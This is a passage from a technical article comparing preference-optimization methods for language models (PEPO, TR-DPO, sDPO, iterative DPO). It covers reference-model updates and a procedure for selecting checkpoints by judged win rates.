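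Best-epoch scores can't show whether a method is safe to train for longer, but Barla and colleagues also plotted win rates during training. With enough adapters, PEPO's win rates rose and then stabilized, while plain DPO's eventually fell. Three adapters were enough for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models.

Comparing the methods by epoch somewhat favors PEPO. With three adapters and the same batch size, each adapter repeats its pairs as often as plain DPO does but makes only a third as many updates, so six epochs give it as many updates as plain DPO makes in two. The stable curves could therefore be partly due to less training per adapter. Plotting win rate against updates per adapter, or running plain DPO on one subset for the same number of epochs, would help separate the effect of less training from the effect of agreement.

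Adding too many adapters lowered the win rate on Zephyr and Mistral because each adapter had less data. The adapters need only modest extra memory because they share one frozen base model, but generation is slower because the model has to run every adapter. A more exact method generates whole answers and accepts or rejects them according to how well the adapters agree. It had the highest win rate in a test on Llama after one epoch but was also the slowest.

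PEPO also produces a rule for combining adapters instead of a single set of model parameters, so it can be the last stage of training but not the starting point for a later stage. Its guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and responses, which don't share parameters as they would in a language model.

### Updating the reference model

Some methods move the reference model during training. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, describe two versions of one such method, TR-DPO. A hard update replaces the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. A soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way:

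new reference = a × current model + (1 − a) × old reference

Here a is between 0 and 1. TR-DPO is meant to reduce over-optimization, but a hard update resets every margin to zero, which could make the model fit the labels of repeated pairs more strongly.

In the earlier idealized calculation, resetting the reference model with a hard update after each pass would make every pass add 0.85 to the margin. Measured against the original model, the margin would reach 2.6 after three passes instead of 1.8, and 8.5 after ten instead of 3.0. These resets would also undermine IPO, because the pair would get a new target gap of 5 relative to each new reference model.

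Lee and colleagues object that TR-DPO updates its reference model on a schedule, whether or not the update is useful, and that this can cause unnecessary KL divergence. TR-DPO also takes more computation. If the reference model is fixed, a developer can calculate its probabilities once and reuse them on every pass, but Hugging Face's software doesn't allow this when the reference model changes.

Another method, sDPO, splits the preference dataset into parts and trains on them in turn, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. A developer with 60,000 pairs could train on 20,000 in each of three stages. Because no pair appears twice, resetting the reference doesn't repeatedly strengthen the same label. sDPO is therefore a way to use a large dataset in stages, and it doesn't help a developer get more out of a small one. If the developer went through all three parts again,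 the resets would strengthen the same labels repeatedly.

### Regenerating responses between passes

A developer can also keep the prompts but replace the responses and their rankings. The current model writes new responses, a judge ranks them, and the model trains on the new pairs in the next pass. Because these pairs contain text the model has not trained on, they can reveal faults that the old pairs could not. If the support assistant has begun to invent delivery dates, some of its new replies will include them, and the judge can rank those replies lower.

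Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of one epoch each, using 12,000 training examples from Anthropic's data. After each round, the model generated new responses to the training prompts, a reward model scored them, and the researchers deliberately flipped 10% of the resulting labels. In ordinary iterative DPO, performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

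New responses were therefore not enough to prevent a decline. The cause is unclear, because each round also used the previous round's model as its reference and the labels were noisy. A run with new responses and a fixed reference model would show which change caused the decline.

Fu and Xue's remedy is to build the next reference model from a weighted average of the parameters of all earlier models. They choose the weights to increase the preference for chosen responses, and add a term that keeps any one model from dominating the average. The final model's answers beat the SFT model's 63.0% of the time without that term, 68.4% with the term at its best setting, and 64.8% when it was set too strong. The developer has to store every earlier model and train the averaging weights, as well as generate and label new responses. If the judge makes the same mistake in every round, neither generating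 new responses nor averaging the models will correct it.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its answers

Barla and colleagues argue that early stopping isn't an option because a developer can't monitor answer quality during training. Their own experiments judged answers after every epoch, however, so the obstacle is mainly cost. A developer can save checkpoints and test them afterwards:

1. Before training, set aside two groups of prompts, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for the final test. Remove any that closely resemble training prompts.
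2. Save several checkpoints during the first epoch, since quality can peak there, and at least one in each later epoch. Include the starting model among the candidates.
3. Have every candidate answer the selection prompts with the same generation settings. Ask a judge to compare each answer with the starting model's, in both orders, and record answer length and KL divergence.
4. Choose the checkpoint with the highest win rate. If an earlier one is within the margin of error, prefer it, because it has usually moved less from the reference model.
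5. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model once on the final prompts, using a different judge and some human ratings.

Using the same selection prompts for every checkpoint makes small differences easier to detect. If two checkpoints with win rates near 50% are tested on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If both answer the same 1,000 prompts and get the same verdict on 80% of them, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

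Choosing a good stopping point can reduce the need for a special loss. In the summarization runs with β = 0.05, DPO's best result in the table was 55.8%, well within the error of χPO's 56.5%. On that task, χPO's main benefit was that its results depended less on when training stopped. This doesn't hold at β = 0.005, where DPO did badly at every number of epochs tested.

Choosing among many candidates can also overfit to the judge's verdicts. Four training methods, three values of β and five checkpoints per run make 60 candidates. On 256 prompts, choosing the best of 60 would raise the selection bias to about 7 percentage points, from the 3.6 calculated earlier for five equally good checkpoints.

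The fresh prompts in the final test remove that bias, but they don't reveal a judge's consistent preferences. Suppose one checkpoint would win 60% of human comparisons and another 57%, but the second writes longer answers and the judge's preference for length adds 5 points to its score. The judge will favour the second checkpoint on any large set of prompts. The risk is greatest when the same judge labelled the training pairs, because training has already moved the model towards that judge's preferences. Fu and Xue used one reward model both to label new pairs and to score the finished models, so their separate win rates from GPT-4.1-nano are more useful evidence.
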